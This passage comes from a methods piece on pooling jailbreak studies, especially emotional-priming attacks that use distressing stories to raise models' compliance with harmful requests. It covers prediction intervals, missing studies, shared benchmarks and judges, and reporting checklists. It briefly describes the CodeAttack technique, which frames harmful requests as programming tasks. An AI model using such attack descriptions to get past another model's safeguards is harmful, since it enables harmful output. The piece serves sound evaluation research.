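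Next, the analyst has to estimate how much the true effect varies between studies. The two experiments with angry speech on Qwen2-Audio suggest it can vary widely even on one model. Qian and Li's counts give an odds ratio of about 13, while Feng and colleagues' rates give about 0.8.

The final result should include a *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect on a new model is likely to fall. It differs from the confidence interval around the average effect, which can be narrow even when the models differ widely. *Introduction to Meta-Analysis* (Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues, 2009), a standard textbook that Kuznetsov and colleagues also cite for their effect-size formula, calculates it as

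average effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true effects between studies, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of studies falls. The value of t is close to 1.96 with many studies and 4.30 with four.

### An example with four studies

Suppose four teams each test a different model with the same kind of distressing story and a matched calm version. In this invented example, each team's log odds ratio has a standard error of 0.20.

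| Study | Odds ratio | Logarithm of the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| C | 2.2 | 0.79 |
| D | 3.0 | 1.10 |

The four logarithms have an average of 0.62, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.86, and a variance of 0.165. Chance error within each study accounts for 0.20², or 0.04, of that variance, and the remaining 0.125 is the estimate of τ². The standard error of the average is √(0.165 / 4), or 0.20.

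The prediction interval is therefore 0.62 ± 4.30 × √(0.125 + 0.041), or −1.14 to 2.37. Converting back from logarithms gives odds ratios from 0.32 to 10.7.

| Question | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| What is the effect, if it is identical on every model? | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| What is the average effect, if models differ? | 0.97 to 3.5 |
| What will the effect be on a new model? | 0.32 to 10.7 |

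All four studies found that distress increased compliance, and an analyst who assumed a single true effect would report a precise, significant result. But if a new model answers 2% of harmful requests after the calm story, the prediction interval for the distressing story runs from 0.7% to 18%, so distress could also make that model less likely to comply.

The prediction interval is wide partly because there are only four studies and partly because the models really differ. Twenty studies with the same average and τ² would give an interval of 0.86 to 4.0. More studies would narrow it only slightly further, because the differences between models would remain.

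The estimate of τ² is very uncertain here. Its square root, the standard deviation of the true effects, is estimated at 0.35, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.5. Borenstein and colleagues warn about this problem when there are very few studies. One reasonable response is to report each result separately without averaging them.

Treating each of the ten models in FreakOut-LLM as a study gives a more encouraging result, with an average odds ratio of 1.7 and a prediction interval of 1.2 to 2.4. However, all ten models received the same stories, requests and neutral texts, so this interval covers a new model tested with those same materials, but not new stories. The variation between models could also be much larger than estimated. If it were at the upper end of its 95% interval, the prediction interval would widen to about 0.5 to 6.

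Any prediction interval is also valid only if the new model resembles the ones already tested. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models, which researchers can run cheaply. A company's newest model, trained after its developers had read these papers, isn't a random draw from that group.

### Results that never appear

Meta-analysis can combine only the results that researchers report. Suppose twenty teams each run the small test described earlier, with 41 cases per condition and true success rates of 22% and 12%. About five of them will find a significant difference, and those five will overstate its size. If the other fifteen teams publish nothing, a reader will see five studies that agree, and pooling them would narrow the confidence interval around an estimate that is too large.

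Statisticians look for missing studies by checking whether effects are larger in small studies than in big ones. This check has little power with fewer than about ten studies, and no single form of emotional attack has been studied that many times.

Selection can also happen within a study. A tester tries several stories, drops the ones that fail and reports the rest, perhaps thinking of the early attempts as practice. Such choices can change the result considerably. Maple and colleagues describe CodeAttack, a jailbreak that presents the request as a programming task. On Claude 2, it succeeded 24% of the time in Python and 74% in Go. A paper that reported only the Go figure would have been accurate about that test but misleading about the attack. Later papers make this worse when they treat the highest published figure as the attack's normal performance.

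### Studies that share their parts

Pooling normally treats studies as independent, but jailbreak studies often use the same materials. Kuznetsov and colleagues took all their requests from AdvBench, and so did Feng and colleagues for their recordings. Using a different collection doesn't always avoid the overlap, since *JailbreakBench* (2024) took 18% of its requests from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related collection. If a developer has trained a model on AdvBench, the success rate will be lower in every study that tests it with those requests. Studies also reuse the same small models. Miao and colleagues' experiment used only Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, both of which are also in FreakOut-LLM.

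When several studies use the same judge, its errors can bias them all in the same direction. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) compared the HarmBench classifier's verdicts with human grading and found that its false-positive rate ranged from 1% on GPT-4o to 43% on a model defended by circuit breaking. One cause was responses written as fiction, with no usable harmful content. If frightening stories make models reply with fiction more often, every priming study that relied on this classifier could overstate the effect, and the studies would appear to confirm one another.

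The design effect for responses to a single story also applies to studies. If the errors of four studies have a correlation of 0.5 because the studies share requests and a judge, the four provide as much information as 1.6 independent studies (4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5)).

### Making the next study count for more

A tester can limit selective reporting with *preregistration*, which means publishing a dated analysis plan before collecting the results. The tester can still depart from the plan, but readers can see where. Some journals accept a study based on its plan, so a finding of no effect gets published too.

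Testing on held-out scenarios guards against prompts that work only on the cases used to develop them. Miao and colleagues wrote 48 templates for their emotional statements, eight for each of six kinds of expression, and kept two of each kind for the final test. They also split their 512 base requests in half and chose the strength of their method on the first half. This protects well against tuning to the test cases, but the same team wrote all the templates, and templates from another team would be a harder test.

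Replication is most informative when it changes the materials that earlier studies shared. Repeating FreakOut-LLM with the same thirteen scenarios and classifier would mainly check the original calculations. A team that wrote new stories, took requests from outside AdvBench and used another judge could find out whether the effect comes from stress or from the five texts used to evoke it. But if the result differed, the team wouldn't know which change was responsible unless it also ran the original materials on the same models.

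Publishing the verdict on every response also makes studies easier to pool. Without these verdicts, a meta-analyst usually can't match the result for each emotional prompt with the result for its control, and has to guess at the standard error. The harmful responses themselves can stay private or be shared only with researchers who agree to conditions.

### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues, Maple and colleagues, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* each recommend some of the items below. The rest are needed to pool the studies' results.

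- The claim that the success rate is meant to support, and the attack, requests and models it applies to
- The source of the base requests and the rule for selecting them
- The exact model versions, test dates, system prompts and generation settings
- The number of separately written emotional scenarios, including any that the tester tried and dropped
- The number of cases and successes in the emotional condition and in each control condition
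- The number of attempts per request, and whether the rate counts responses or requests
- The definition of success, and the judge's error rates for each condition and target model
- A confidence interval for the difference between conditions that accounts for repeated use of the same stories and requests
- The comparisons planned before the test, listed separately from those added afterwards
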